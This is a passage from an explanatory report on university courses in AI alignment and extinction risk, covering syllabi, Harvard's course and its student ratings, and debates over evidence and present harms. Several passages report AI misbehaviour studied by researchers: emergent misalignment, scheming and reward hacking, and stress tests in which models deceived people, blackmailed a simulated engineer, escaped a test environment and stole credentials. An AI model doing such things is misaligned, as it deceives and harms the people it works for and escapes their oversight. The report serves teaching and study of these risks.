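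Rivka Galchen reported in *The New Yorker* that Holz thought of the class after a run of discoveries about black holes had left him low and wanting to do something that "felt relevant". He told Newswise that he and Evans had not come in "with an agenda". The readings are more balanced on some threats than others. The 2024 readings on climate change included the introduction to Hannah Ritchie's *Not the End of the World*, which argues against despair. The required readings on AI all came from people who consider the danger serious, as did those in the earlier syllabus, *Are We Doomed?* (Holz and Evans, 2021). Hazan's list at Princeton, by contrast, had a section on criticism of AI risk, including an article called "Don't Fear the Terminator".

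Philosophy departments teach both subjects. LaCroix (2021) offered a seminar on alignment, *Artificial Intelligence and the Value-Alignment Problem*, to philosophy students at Toronto more than two years before Grosse's computer science course. At the University of Southern California, Jeff Sanford Russell's *The End of the World* uses extinction to teach expected utility theory, a method for comparing risky choices by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. By this method, if every life has equal value, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 10,000 people is worth as much as saving ten for certain. Students apply the theory to saving the world, eating meat, voting and going to church, and they study puzzles about the theory itself.

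In autumn 2023 another philosophy lecturer taught a 15-week course on AI risk to students from many majors. It began with three weeks on how AI works and what it could do at the time. Later weeks covered machine consciousness, duties to future people, technical alignment and regulation.

### How much class time goes to extinction

The table counts a session as being about extinction or takeover if its title or listed topics mention extinction, existential risk or AI taking control from people. It leaves out holidays and optional project workshops.

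| Course | Teaching sessions | On extinction or AI takeover | Assessed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, Human-AI Alignment, 2023 | 28 | 1 | Paper analysis and discussion 30%, project 30%, homework 20%, quizzes 10%, literature survey and proposal 10% |
| Princeton, AI Safety & Alignment, 2025 | 12 | 0 | Project 50%, debates 35%, participation 15% |
| Stanford, CS120, 2025 | 18 | 0 | Weekly quizzes, final project, peer reviews |
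| Harvard, CS 2881R, 2025 | 13 | 0 | Replication project, research paper and poster |
| Oxford, AI Safety and Alignment, 2025 | 4 days, plus a day of guest talks | 0 in the 4 days | Laboratory work and a 1,500-word report |
| Toronto, AI Alignment, 2024 | One semester | No count; about half on idealised models of powerful AI | Two homeworks, a paper presentation, a project |
| Stanford, Aligning Superintelligence | Schedule open only to students and auditors | No count; whole course on superintelligence | Opinion, review or research paper |
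| Stanford, Preventing Human Extinction | One quarter | Whole course; AI is one of four threats | Discussion and writing |
| Chicago, Are We Doomed?, 2024 | 9 | Whole course; 1 session on AI | Creative projects; weekly memos in 2021 |

Utah's schedule lists 28 classes, not counting the entries for Labor Day and the final report deadline. Only the class on 20 November is about existential risk, and students read an overview of catastrophic AI risks for it. Each class lasted 80 minutes, so the whole course ran for more than 37 hours.

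The session of Stanford's CS120 that comes closest to AI takeover is probably "Electric Sheep: What Is Intelligence and Does It Want?" It was an ordinary class in the 2024 schedule, which has 19 sessions, none of them on extinction. In autumn 2025, Stanford listed it as a recorded lecture with optional attendance, while attendance at other classes was compulsory.

A zero in the table means only that no session had extinction or takeover as its stated topic. Harvard had a class on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and another on scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people testing it. Both ideas are part of the usual argument that AI could take control, which students may well have discussed. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety* covers power-seeking in week 10 of 12, along with corrigibility, the property of letting people correct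 or stop a system. The philosophy lecturer's course had a four-week unit called "AI and the future of humanity", but no week with extinction in the title.

Titles can also be wrong. Chicago's 2024 syllabus lists the topics of the 18 January meeting as social media, fake news and the attack on the Capitol, but the guest was the climate writer David Wallace-Wells and most of the readings concern climate change. The same list of topics appears in the 2021 syllabus, so the teachers probably forgot to change it.

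Most technical courses give extinction a small share of their time, even by a generous count. Their students don't spend a semester on AI takeover, as a critic might fear, but a university also can't rely on these courses to examine the case for extinction risk thoroughly. A student who took only CS120 could learn a lot about testing AI systems without hearing a full argument for or against the claim that such systems might kill everyone.

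### What students have to do

Several technical courses give marks for criticising research. In Princeton's debates, Henderson tells the critics to name the experiments a paper lacks rather than complain generally that the evidence is weak. A team project counts for half of the course mark and starts with a short grant proposal stating a hypothesis and how the team will test it.

At Utah, Brown's (2023) syllabus for *Human-AI Alignment* assigns students different roles when they discuss a paper. One might act as a peer reviewer and another as someone in industry deciding whether the method is useful. Students change roles during the semester, so nobody is always the enthusiast or the sceptic. The University of Toronto's (2024) course also requires a paper presentation, along with two written homeworks and a final project.

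Chicago's assignments are harder to judge. In 2024, one group made a board game about building a space-faring civilisation while surviving disasters, with trivia questions about the course. In 2021, students designed a portfolio of doomsday bunkers and rewrote a children's bedtime book for the apocalypse. Such projects can show understanding, but neither syllabus includes a marking scheme, so an outsider can't tell what separates a good project from a poor one.

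### Inside Harvard's course

Harvard's course gives the most detailed picture of what students do. Barak (2025), in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, wrote that he would limit class size to keep discussion effective and because computing power was scarce. Applicants had to complete a "homework zero" by 4 August, a month before the first lecture.

The homework was to repeat a version of an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model to write computer code with security holes, and it then gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. To repeat such an experiment, a student trains a model on bad examples, asks it unrelated questions, and compares its answers with those of the same model before the extra training. Barak offered applicants up to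 $40 for computing costs, and the staff chose students by their homework, interest and background.

Barak introduced the subject with a chart of possible futures, from utopia to catastrophe. OpenAI's o3 model had condensed published predictions into nine scenarios, including an AI plateau, mass unemployment, digital dictatorship and a takeover that could kill up to seven billion people. Barak warned that the figures were only illustrative. He said the course would focus on measuring risks and on whether each problem, or each remedy, gets better or worse as AI systems grow.

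The class met once a week for almost three hours. In most weeks, a group of volunteers also presented an experiment related to the lecture, for no credit. For the midterm, a second replication assignment, students recreated a result from one of five papers and added a change of their own, such as testing whether the effect also appeared in a different model. This work suits a young field because a published result may depend on one model or on the wording of a few questions.

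For the final project, students wrote a five- to ten-page paper in the style of a machine learning conference and presented a poster. Most worked in groups of two to four. They could extend a replication or investigate a question of their own, and each group had to meet a teaching fellow and write a one-page proposal. Two groups looked for ways to identify an unknown AI model by asking it as few questions as possible. Another studied "AI psychosis", in which long conversations with a chatbot seem to feed a person's delusions.

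### What Harvard's students thought of it

Harvard's official survey compares most of the ratings with the department's average:

| Question | Answers | Course mean (out of 5) | Department mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Course materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 32 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on students' work | 32 | 3.59 | 3.68 |
| Instructor overall | 29 | 4.55 | 4.40 |
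| Instructor's feedback on assignments | 16 | 3.94 | 4.37 |

Of the course's 65 students, 30 gave no overall rating. If they would have rated it about 3.5 on average, the course's true mean would have matched the department's published mean. That is possible but fairly pessimistic, and other courses have missing answers too. Self-selection was also stronger than is common in electives, because everyone in the class had done homework over the summer to get a place.

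Students found the course manageable. The 32 who answered rated its difficulty at 2.78 out of 5 on average, with 17 calling it moderate, 10 easy or very easy, and 5 difficult. They reported working an average of about five and a half hours a week outside class. The course had mathematical prerequisites, but one student wrote that it "doesn't use any real math", and several others asked for more technical lectures or problem sets.

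The comments in Harvard's report are mostly enthusiastic, especially about the guest speakers and the projects. Many of the complaints are about organisation. The staff announced the projects late and changed deadlines at short notice, and students had to use several websites. Some students received detailed feedback and others hardly any, which may explain why feedback scored lower.

The strongest criticism came from a student who wrote that the course took current industry work on AI safety "as gospel". The student wanted more discussion with the whole class and more encouragement to question the guests. The student also wrote that the staff had discouraged controversy by recording almost every meeting and putting it on YouTube. Almost the same passage appears under two separate questions, so it is probably one person's view.

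Most students seem to have felt free to disagree. Of the 29 who answered the question, 27 said they were comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics, and 29 of 31 said most students listened with an open mind. But students can feel comfortable in a class that rarely tests its speakers' claims, so these answers don't settle the complaint about the guests. Some of the 21 students who answered a separate questionnaire from the teaching staff also wanted more critical discussion.

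Several students called parts of the course speculative. One mainly meant the lectures on AI's effects on society. Another called the course "Fake, but in an interesting way" and told future students not to expect to learn more machine learning. The course had no session on extinction, so students may find an alignment course speculative even when it leaves extinction out.

These ratings don't show how much the students learned. The students' papers and posters are better evidence, because an outsider can check whether an experiment supports its conclusion. But even good projects would not show how much of the students' skill came from the course, since applicants had to train and test a model for homework zero before the course began.

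### Changes in beliefs and plans

Harvard also asked students whether the course had affected their plans for study or work. Of the 32 who answered, 18 said "quite a bit" or "very much so", and one said "not at all". The mean was 3.63 out of 5. Harvard did not ask which way their plans had changed, so a student who decided against AI safety could have given the same answer as one who decided to make it a career. The written comments suggest that more students moved towards the field than away from it. Barak wrote in his syllabus that he would see it as a great success if graduates of the course worked in AI safety anywhere, including for OpenAI's competitors.

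About a dozen students described how the course had changed their views on AI or AI safety. One now considered AI safety "the world's most important problem" and wanted to work on it. Another took some risks of misalignment more seriously but still saw AI as a "normal technology" whose main harms would be job losses, scams and cyberattacks. A third had never believed that AI would take over in the short term and felt that the course supported this view. Several wrote mainly that they now understood the subject better or saw more ways to work on it. There is little sign in these comments that the course convinced students that AI would lead to doom.

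There is less evidence from the extinction classes. Stanford quoted Vinjai Vale, who said that taking the class as a first-year student had led to his interest in the technical and regulatory problems of AI. The university presumably chose him because he had something positive to say. The teachers expected about 40 students at the first class in 2019 and nearly 100 came, but this shows interest in the subject before the teaching started.

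Princeton's debates use a method that could give better evidence. Students in the audience score each paper before and after the debate, and Henderson shows the class both results. A teacher could similarly ask students in the first and last weeks how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and what work they hope to do. Harvard could also have questioned the applicants who did not get a place. If their views and plans changed as much over the autumn as those of the enrolled students, the course would probably not be the cause. The comparison would be fairest if the staff chose students by lottery from the applicants whose homework was good enough, since otherwise the best-prepared people would all be in the class.

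### Hope and anxiety

Teachers of the extinction classes worry about frightening students and plan their lessons accordingly. Edwards said that whenever he and Luby talk about a problem, they also discuss possible solutions. Holz told the University of Chicago Magazine that a big challenge was to inform people "without leaving them despondent". He admitted elsewhere that there were times in the class "when you'd just rather not know".

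Some students have found the teaching reassuring. Audrey Scott, who took Chicago's class in 2024, said that seeing other people take the questions seriously made her feel less alone. At Harvard, one student reported learning not to fear the rapid growth of AI and to approach it with "cautious optimism". Another took comfort from the number of people working on the problem. These are individual comments, and students who became anxious might not have told the university or might have stopped attending.

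The University of Chicago Magazine judged from the final projects, which included a "recipe" for clean water, that many students had left the class with hope. The projects are a poor guide to students' feelings, because students may have made hopeful ones simply to follow the instructions. For the last week of the 2021 class, Holz and Evans asked students to make an object from the year 2051 and, as an added challenge, to imagine a world that had overcome a major threat. They wrote that the purpose was "to end the course fixed on hope and possibility".

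## Why teach the material in ordinary university courses?

Supporters of these courses argue that the stakes are high, that the field needs trained researchers, and that academics can check its results. They also argue that a course makes a scattered literature easier to judge, and that students will hear claims about AI and extinction anyway. These reasons support different kinds of teaching. A shortage of researchers is a reason to teach a demanding course to a few students, while the spread of claims about extinction is a reason to teach many students for an hour or two. The main objection is that the subject takes attention away from harms that AI already causes.

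### A small chance of a very large disaster

The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) uses this rule to argue that scientists should take existential risk from AI seriously. Price, a philosopher, has a stake in the subject because he helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but safety engineers follow the same rule.

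Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 1986 its managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make a seal fail, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the real risk at about one in 100. For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit of one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights. Even at that level, the expected loss among eight billion people would be 800 lives.

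One objection is that anybody could demand attention for anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that people should consider the expertise of whoever gives the warning, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. How much weight those estimates deserve depends on the evidence.

Even if Price is right, he has shown only that people shouldn't dismiss the risk. Governments could spend a lot on tracking asteroids without any university teaching a course on them. To justify a course, supporters also have to show that teaching would help and that universities can teach the subject competently.

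In *Technology Education and Existential Risk*, Stoor accepts that the stakes may be enormous and is more cautious because of it. He warns that premature decisions about the curriculum could do more harm than good even if the fears are justified, partly because the subject could become politicised. Stoor was writing about compulsory schooling in Sweden, and a university elective can do less damage. But a lecturer who can't tell a solid result from a weak one will pass on mistakes, and high stakes make those mistakes more serious.

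Some universities can meet this condition. Professors of machine learning at Princeton, Toronto and Harvard already use the techniques they teach and can tell whether a student's experiment works. They have less to rely on when they go beyond the published literature. Roger Grosse warned his Toronto students that most of his lecture topics had never been part of such a course, and thanked them for being "the guinea pigs". Extinction courses have a different problem, because hardly anyone is an expert on all of viruses, nuclear war, climate and AI. Stanford and Chicago each used two professors, and Chicago added a guest every week. The stakes are therefore a good reason to offer a course only where qualified people can teach it.

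### Training researchers

Few people dispute that alignment research takes skill. Supporters of university training also have to show that courses develop this skill, that they do so better than other programmes, and that graduates go on to use it for safety.

Some evidence suggests that courses give students real practice. Harvard's students repeated published experiments and then designed variations, and Princeton's had to state a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. But one semester won't turn a beginner into a researcher. Harvard's head teaching fellow thought the course would have gone less well with undergraduates, because it depended on students who wanted to learn and would put up with vague instructions.

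He also worried about AI coding tools. Students had to add a variation, which took slightly more than running a coding agent on the original authors' software, but he expected that even this might become too easy. If it does, courses will have to give more of their marks for choosing the right test and noticing when a result looks wrong.

Students can learn the basic concepts outside universities. The non-profit BlueDot Impact has run an alignment course that starts with machine learning and gives participants time to debate the ideas. A university can add months of supervision, computing power and a teacher with the authority to fail a bad project. These resources matter much more to students who want to do research than to those who want an introduction.

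It is harder to know how graduates will use what they learn. Training a chatbot on human preferences can make it less likely to help a criminal, but also makes it easier to sell. A student who learns the method may help a company release products faster. The course would still have trained a good engineer, but whether it made AI safer would depend on the engineer's job.

### Checking published results

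Harvard's head teaching fellow also wrote that many AI safety papers essentially report that somebody tried something and it worked. He came away thinking that academics could contribute by finding out how robust the results are, when they fail and what the papers leave unstated.

Suppose a company reports that a new kind of training stops its chatbot from flattering users. A class could try the same training on three other models and reword the test questions. It might find that the training stops chatbots from calling every idea "brilliant" but not from agreeing with whatever the user believes. The company has little commercial reason to spend months looking for that flaw in its own method.

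The best argument for a university course is that students can check the research by repeating experiments. People who think the fears of extinction are absurd have as much reason to check it as people who are terrified, and students learn from repeating an experiment whether or not the result holds.

Academics usually gain more from new findings than from repeating old ones, although this is less of a problem for students who get marks for the work. A student whose replication fails may have made a mistake, so several groups should try the same experiment before anyone concludes that the original was wrong. Harvard's students preferred projects on "flashy" topics, so if students choose freely, duller results may go unchecked even when companies rely on them. Teachers may therefore need to assign some of the papers.

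Arguments need checking, just as experiments do. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe that critics of the idea that AI poses an existential risk have mostly made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and that few scholars have developed it rigorously. Sceptics might therefore want more seminars on the subject, where their arguments would get the careful treatment they lack.

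### Organising a scattered literature

Grosse said he also taught his course because many of the basic ideas in alignment were scattered across the internet in forms that made them hard to absorb or evaluate. He used research papers where he could, had students present topics with a good published literature, and lectured on the rest.

Research on extinction is scattered in a different way. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe separate communities that study particular dangers, disaster response and risk communication, and call for stronger connections between them. They also note that there is little data on such rare or unprecedented events. By about 2018, when Stanford's extinction class was just beginning, they could already list courses or workshops covering existential risk at Copenhagen, Gothenburg, Warwick and Harvard.

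Students don't need a university to get an organised reading list. BlueDot Impact's curriculum provides one, and anyone can read a public syllabus. Organising the material can even mislead students. If week four of a course pairs a peer-reviewed paper with a blog post, students may assume that both have passed the same checks. The teacher has to tell them which claims other researchers have tested and which mainly became popular on a forum. An independent academic is well placed to do this, so the argument that university courses improve access to the material depends on having a critical teacher.

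### Claims that students meet anyway

When Paul Edwards began teaching Stanford's extinction class, he expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. According to the Anchorage Daily News, he soon found that some were already more concerned that AI could become as smart as people and destroy them.

Such claims have since reached a wider public. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) criticises two 2025 works, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for treating disaster as almost certain. He argues that both rest on the same chain of claims: AI will improve itself very quickly, this will produce a system far more capable than people, and the system's goals will turn out to be lethal.

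A teacher could spend one class on that chain. A student who gives each of the three steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier steps happen, should give the whole chain a 12.5% chance. That is far from certain, but far above any risk Price would let people ignore. Students can then argue about whether 50% was reasonable for each step.

In *Science education at a time of existential risk*, Reiss (2023) argues for more teaching of this kind in schools. He thinks people need to understand existential threats before societies can deal with them, and that the threats can make ordinary science more interesting. For example, a physics teacher could use an asteroid to explain projectile motion. Reiss also warns against simply adding more to the curriculum.

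A little evidence suggests that even younger students can handle the moral questions. Stoor asked Swedish pupils aged 14 and 15 to compare a nuclear war that killed almost everyone with the later deaths of the last survivors. Of the 93 who returned the questionnaire, 47 said the final extinction would be much worse than the war. The pupils attended one academically strong school and were about to hear a lecture on existential risk, so they don't represent teenagers in general.

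Nobody has shown that a course makes students better at judging popular claims about AI. The people who would benefit most are unlikely to take an alignment elective, since students had to train a model to get into Harvard's course. The citizenship argument is therefore a better reason for short units in courses that many students take than for an elective.

### Does the subject crowd out present harms?

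Timnit Gebru's complaint that talk of rogue AI has "hijacked" the conversation is mainly about public debate. In a Washington Post article, she and other AI ethicists argued that this talk drowns out calls to deal with existing harms, such as AI models that use artists' work without payment.

In a 2023 reply, Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy traced both algorithmic racism and the theoretical dangers of AI to systems not doing what their programmers intended. He agreed that algorithmic racism deserves a robust response, but said the theoretical dangers had received too little attention, partly because people saw them as speculative. He compared them to pandemics, which had also seemed theoretical until the coronavirus.

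Grosse told his students nearly the opposite. He wrote that most of today's harms come directly from what people designed AI to do. A company that collects data on millions of customers threatens their privacy even when its system works perfectly. Levine's explanation fits a chatbot that invents a legal case, since its makers wanted accurate answers, but not a surveillance system that follows protesters exactly as the police intended. A course on getting AI to follow its makers' intentions would help only with the first problem.

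Gebru's side argues that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms, but this argument has a gap too. Swoboda and colleagues divide it into two premises. The first is that such talk has increased hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, and turned attention to future systems. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues first question the claim about investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. More money could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer technology away from extreme risks, but their point about cause and effect doesn't depend on where he works.

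*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The stories about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people still considered more likely.

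In the second experiment, however, people who read the existential stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

These experiments tested only a few headlines, and a semester of teaching might have a different effect. They also measured what individuals worry about, while the critics are often more concerned about institutions. A person can worry about several risks at once, but a department has to choose whom to hire for each post. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also distinguishes between individuals and institutions, and leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and regulation.

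Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh write that attention to different risks "needn't be a zero-sum game". This claim is more convincing for a research field, which can attract new money, than for a course with 12 meetings. Reading syllabi is the way to check whether teaching about alignment is crowding out teaching about present harms at universities.

The courses give Gebru's objection little support. The technical courses spend very few sessions on extinction. Some of them omit present harms, but students can often study those elsewhere, as at Princeton, and nearly all the new AI degrees that the Los Angeles Times examined require an ethics course. Most of the alignment courses are electives. But some of their teachers might otherwise have taught AI ethics.

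The syllabi don't fully support Levine either. If present and future harms had the same cause, alignment teachers would probably use mortgage algorithms as a standard example, but they mostly use chatbots. Peter Henderson's later version of the Princeton seminar, which includes reading on child maltreatment software, comes closer to what Levine described.

Experts on AI risk don't divide neatly into one camp worried about present harms and another worried about rogue AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts each chose the three AI risks that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. None of these three risks is simply a present harm or a rogue AI scenario.

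A course could also teach how the two kinds of harm are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI can make other existential dangers worse. For example, if AI-generated lies lead people to refuse a vaccine, a pandemic could kill many more of them. Students would need both AI ethics and public health to study that case.

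### What the guidelines and textbooks include

Present harms have a more secure place in the standard computing curriculum than future ones. *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024), by the professional bodies ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI, gives guidelines on what a computer science degree should contain. Its chapter on AI, ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recommends 12 hours of AI for every computer science student, with three of them on applications and social impact, including bias, fairness, privacy and human oversight. A separate list of compulsory topics on society and ethics, ACM's *SEP CS Core*, adds facial recognition and policing software.

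The AI chapter does not list alignment or human extinction as topics, but it includes some parts of alignment under other names. Every student should learn how to deal with an "underspecified" problem, meaning one whose instructions leave out something important. Inverse reinforcement learning, autonomous weapons and human control of robots are optional.

New guidelines appear only about once a decade, so alignment may not get its own place in them until the 2030s. Individual teachers can add it sooner, since the AI chapter advises them to keep up with advances in the field and consider adding them to their courses. Large language models were added to the chapter itself while it was still being written.

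The best-known general textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, already goes further. Earlier editions assumed that people would give a machine a fixed goal. The fourth edition, published in 2020, changed this basic account of AI to allow for a machine that is uncertain what people want. It also covers the off-switch problem in its material on decision-making methods, and a late chapter on philosophy, ethics and safety discusses bias, surveillance, autonomous weapons and the risks of a badly chosen goal. Norvig served on the committee for the AI chapter of the guidelines, so unfamiliarity with the subject probably doesn't explain the omission there.

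*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), the Center for AI Safety's textbook by Dan Hendrycks, is designed for a separate course. It opens with catastrophic risks, including misuse, rogue AI and a race between developers, before explaining how AI works. Later chapters cover safety engineering, fairness, wellbeing and governance. This range should reassure people who fear that safety courses ignore ethics. The order is more of a concern because students read about the dangers before they know enough to question them, though a teacher could easily start with the second chapter.

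### A separate course, a unit or a degree

When a reviewer of the computing guidelines asked for a separate unit on AI ethics, ACM's *AI Beta Revision Report* (2023) answered that ethics should be taught throughout the subject. The final chapter recommends teaching it alongside the relevant methods rather than in a separate session.

Since the late 2010s, philosophers at Harvard have taught sessions within ordinary computer science courses, each on an ethical problem related to the technical material. Alignment could be taught the same way. After a machine learning lecture on preferences, students could train a small model on people's ratings and look for false answers that score well. A philosopher could then ask whose ratings the company collected and who had no say. The class would cover both reward hacking and a question that Gebru's side cares about in an hour or two.

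A policy or history course could follow Stoor's suggestion to teach existential risk indirectly, either through large changes that technology has already caused or as the extreme end of a range of possible effects. Students might study how nuclear weapons changed international politics before they discuss whether AI could do something similar. They would then have a real case for comparison, and the teacher would need to speculate less.

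Units within existing courses reach more students than electives do and are an easy way for a university to start, but they leave little time for the material. The guidelines suggest giving 4 of the 44 hours in a machine learning course to applications and social impact, so alignment might get one hour. A lecturer who is short of time may drop it. The arguments from training and from checking results depend on students getting far more practice than that, which requires a separate course.

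The case for an alignment degree is currently weak. It would give students the most practice, but few universities have enough teachers, and the methods could change before the first students graduate. A specialisation within a computer science degree would carry less risk. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) lists 73 majors, 89 minors and 118 concentrations or specialisations in AI at American universities, so departments already know how to set up a specialisation. One in alignment could start with two or three courses, and a student who lost interest, or whose speciality went out of date, would still have a computer science degree.

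## Is there enough reliable knowledge to teach?

Researchers know enough about training and testing AI models to fill a course on alignment, and enough about pandemics, nuclear war and climate change to fill most of a course on extinction. They don't know how likely AI is to kill everyone, and they disagree about whether anyone could find out in advance. A lecturer can teach the arguments about that risk, but has no good grounds for presenting any probability as a finding.

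### Why critics say the subject isn't a science

People usually estimate the chance of a disaster by counting how often it has happened. This works fairly well for asteroids, because astronomers can track them and study old craters. NASA puts the risk of an impact this century that would endanger human existence at essentially zero, as Broad and Metz report in *AI could possibly end humanity*.

Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its probability. Humans have survived for so long that the risk from natural dangers such as volcanoes is probably small, and Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess of at most 0.05% per century. But for almost all of that time there were no engineered viruses or AI, so human survival is poor evidence about the risk from either.

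Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected more broadly in September 2026 that scientific claims need to be falsifiable "to avoid the nature of religious arguments". A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation could prove it wrong. Her comments appeared in a CNN story that Scripps News carried as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

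Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. In the same story, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that he was worried about an AI that wouldn't need to take anyone's nuclear weapons because it could make its own, or something more advanced. He may be right, but his reply makes her objection harder to answer, because if a future AI can always think of a method that people can't, ruling out one method after another will never count against the prediction. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, has also found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*.

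Some people who expect a disaster agree that the evidence may not arrive in time. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) expects the basic disagreements to last until it is too late to change course, and concludes that people should pause AI development now. Lecturers still have to tell students that the evidence is weak, even though a government may have to act on it.

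Scientists can sometimes test a claim about extinction. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others compared how fast the reactions could release energy with how fast the atmosphere could lose it. They found that the fire couldn't sustain itself. They could do the calculation because they understood the relevant physics, whereas nobody has equations that predict what an AI far more capable than people would try to do.

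### Forum posts and peer review

Critics also object to how the field has checked its ideas. Paul Edwards liked the writing on the alignment forums but thought it lacked the precision of expert review. He told a reporter, in an article that ran in the Anchorage Daily News, that there was "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

One reason is speed. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn of the non-profit Apollo Research says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has heard other reasons from safety researchers outside universities. Some said everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others said they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper.

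Working this way has drawbacks. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods because they pay too little attention to academic conferences. A reviewer who knew the older work could have pointed out that these methods already existed.

Bias is a more serious problem. A team of researchers quoted by Transformer compared studies of scheming by AI models with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. The team wrote that most of the scheming papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors who had already argued that very powerful AI could be near. The team takes the risk of scheming seriously and wants more careful research on it.

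*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines four activities through which people in AI safety produce and spread ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It finds that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge.

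In this account, recruitment and research support each other. A student might read a book about dangerous AI in a campus club, choose a job at an AI company because of it, and then follow safety research on the same forums that club members use. Ahmed and colleagues argue that evaluating the community's claims requires understanding this culture, and they suggest studying it further.

How people came to a belief doesn't show that it is false, but it matters most when their judgement is the only evidence. If ten forecasters formed their views on the same forum, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who worked separately. The belief's origin matters less when it rests on an experiment that a sceptical class can repeat.

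Peer review also has faults. Overworked reviewers in machine learning have handed so much of the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a major conference, condemned the practice in its ethics rules. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), the issue of First Monday that included Ahmed's study. They argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can publish in mainstream computer science venues, according to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). If they are right, a teacher who wants strong criticism of the field should also look in sociology and philosophy journals.

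### What Cremer and Kemp recommend

Cremer and Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* in 2021, when they worked at the Oxford and Cambridge centres that had done most to establish existential risk studies. They examined the definitions, methods and policy proposals in the field's best-known texts, without collecting new data, and judged the field's approach "not yet fit for purpose".

Apart from the definitions, Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is that researchers who study extinction risk often ask only whether a single hazard could kill everyone. Climate scientists and disaster researchers also ask how exposed and vulnerable people are, and whether the response could itself cause harm. By these methods, a moderate volcanic eruption near vital infrastructure could be worse than its size suggests. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field looking for the one hazard that kills everybody "will end up writing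 science fiction".

Cremer and Kemp recommend that researchers separate the science of extinction from its ethics, state their assumptions openly, and adopt the latest risk-assessment methods from other fields. They also want researchers to bring in people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs, and to let ordinary citizens judge the resulting policies. They criticise writers who played down climate change in work that had not been peer reviewed, including a Google document. Their own critique circulated as a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review, although almost two dozen people commented on a draft.

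An alignment course needs to divide its material into more categories than science and ethics, because it includes experiments on AI models, proofs about hypothetical models, forecasts, and moral arguments. Students can learn to check all four, but they need a different method for each.

### Experiments on AI models

Experimental findings are the best-supported part of the subject. Researchers at Anthropic have seen models deceive people in stress tests and blackmail them in simulated settings. One model broke out of a simulated test environment, stole credentials and attacked other systems while trying to finish its task, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*. These results show what particular models did in particular set-ups, but not how often they would do the same in ordinary use.

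Suppose a class repeats the blackmail test and the model blackmails an imaginary engineer in 5 of 100 runs. The true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. If students reword the instructions and get 9 cases in another 100 runs, they can't yet say that the new wording made a difference. They should also ask how much the researchers pushed the model towards blackmail. A test in which blackmail is the model's only way to reach its goal is weaker evidence than one that also offers several harmless ways.

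### Proofs about idealised agents

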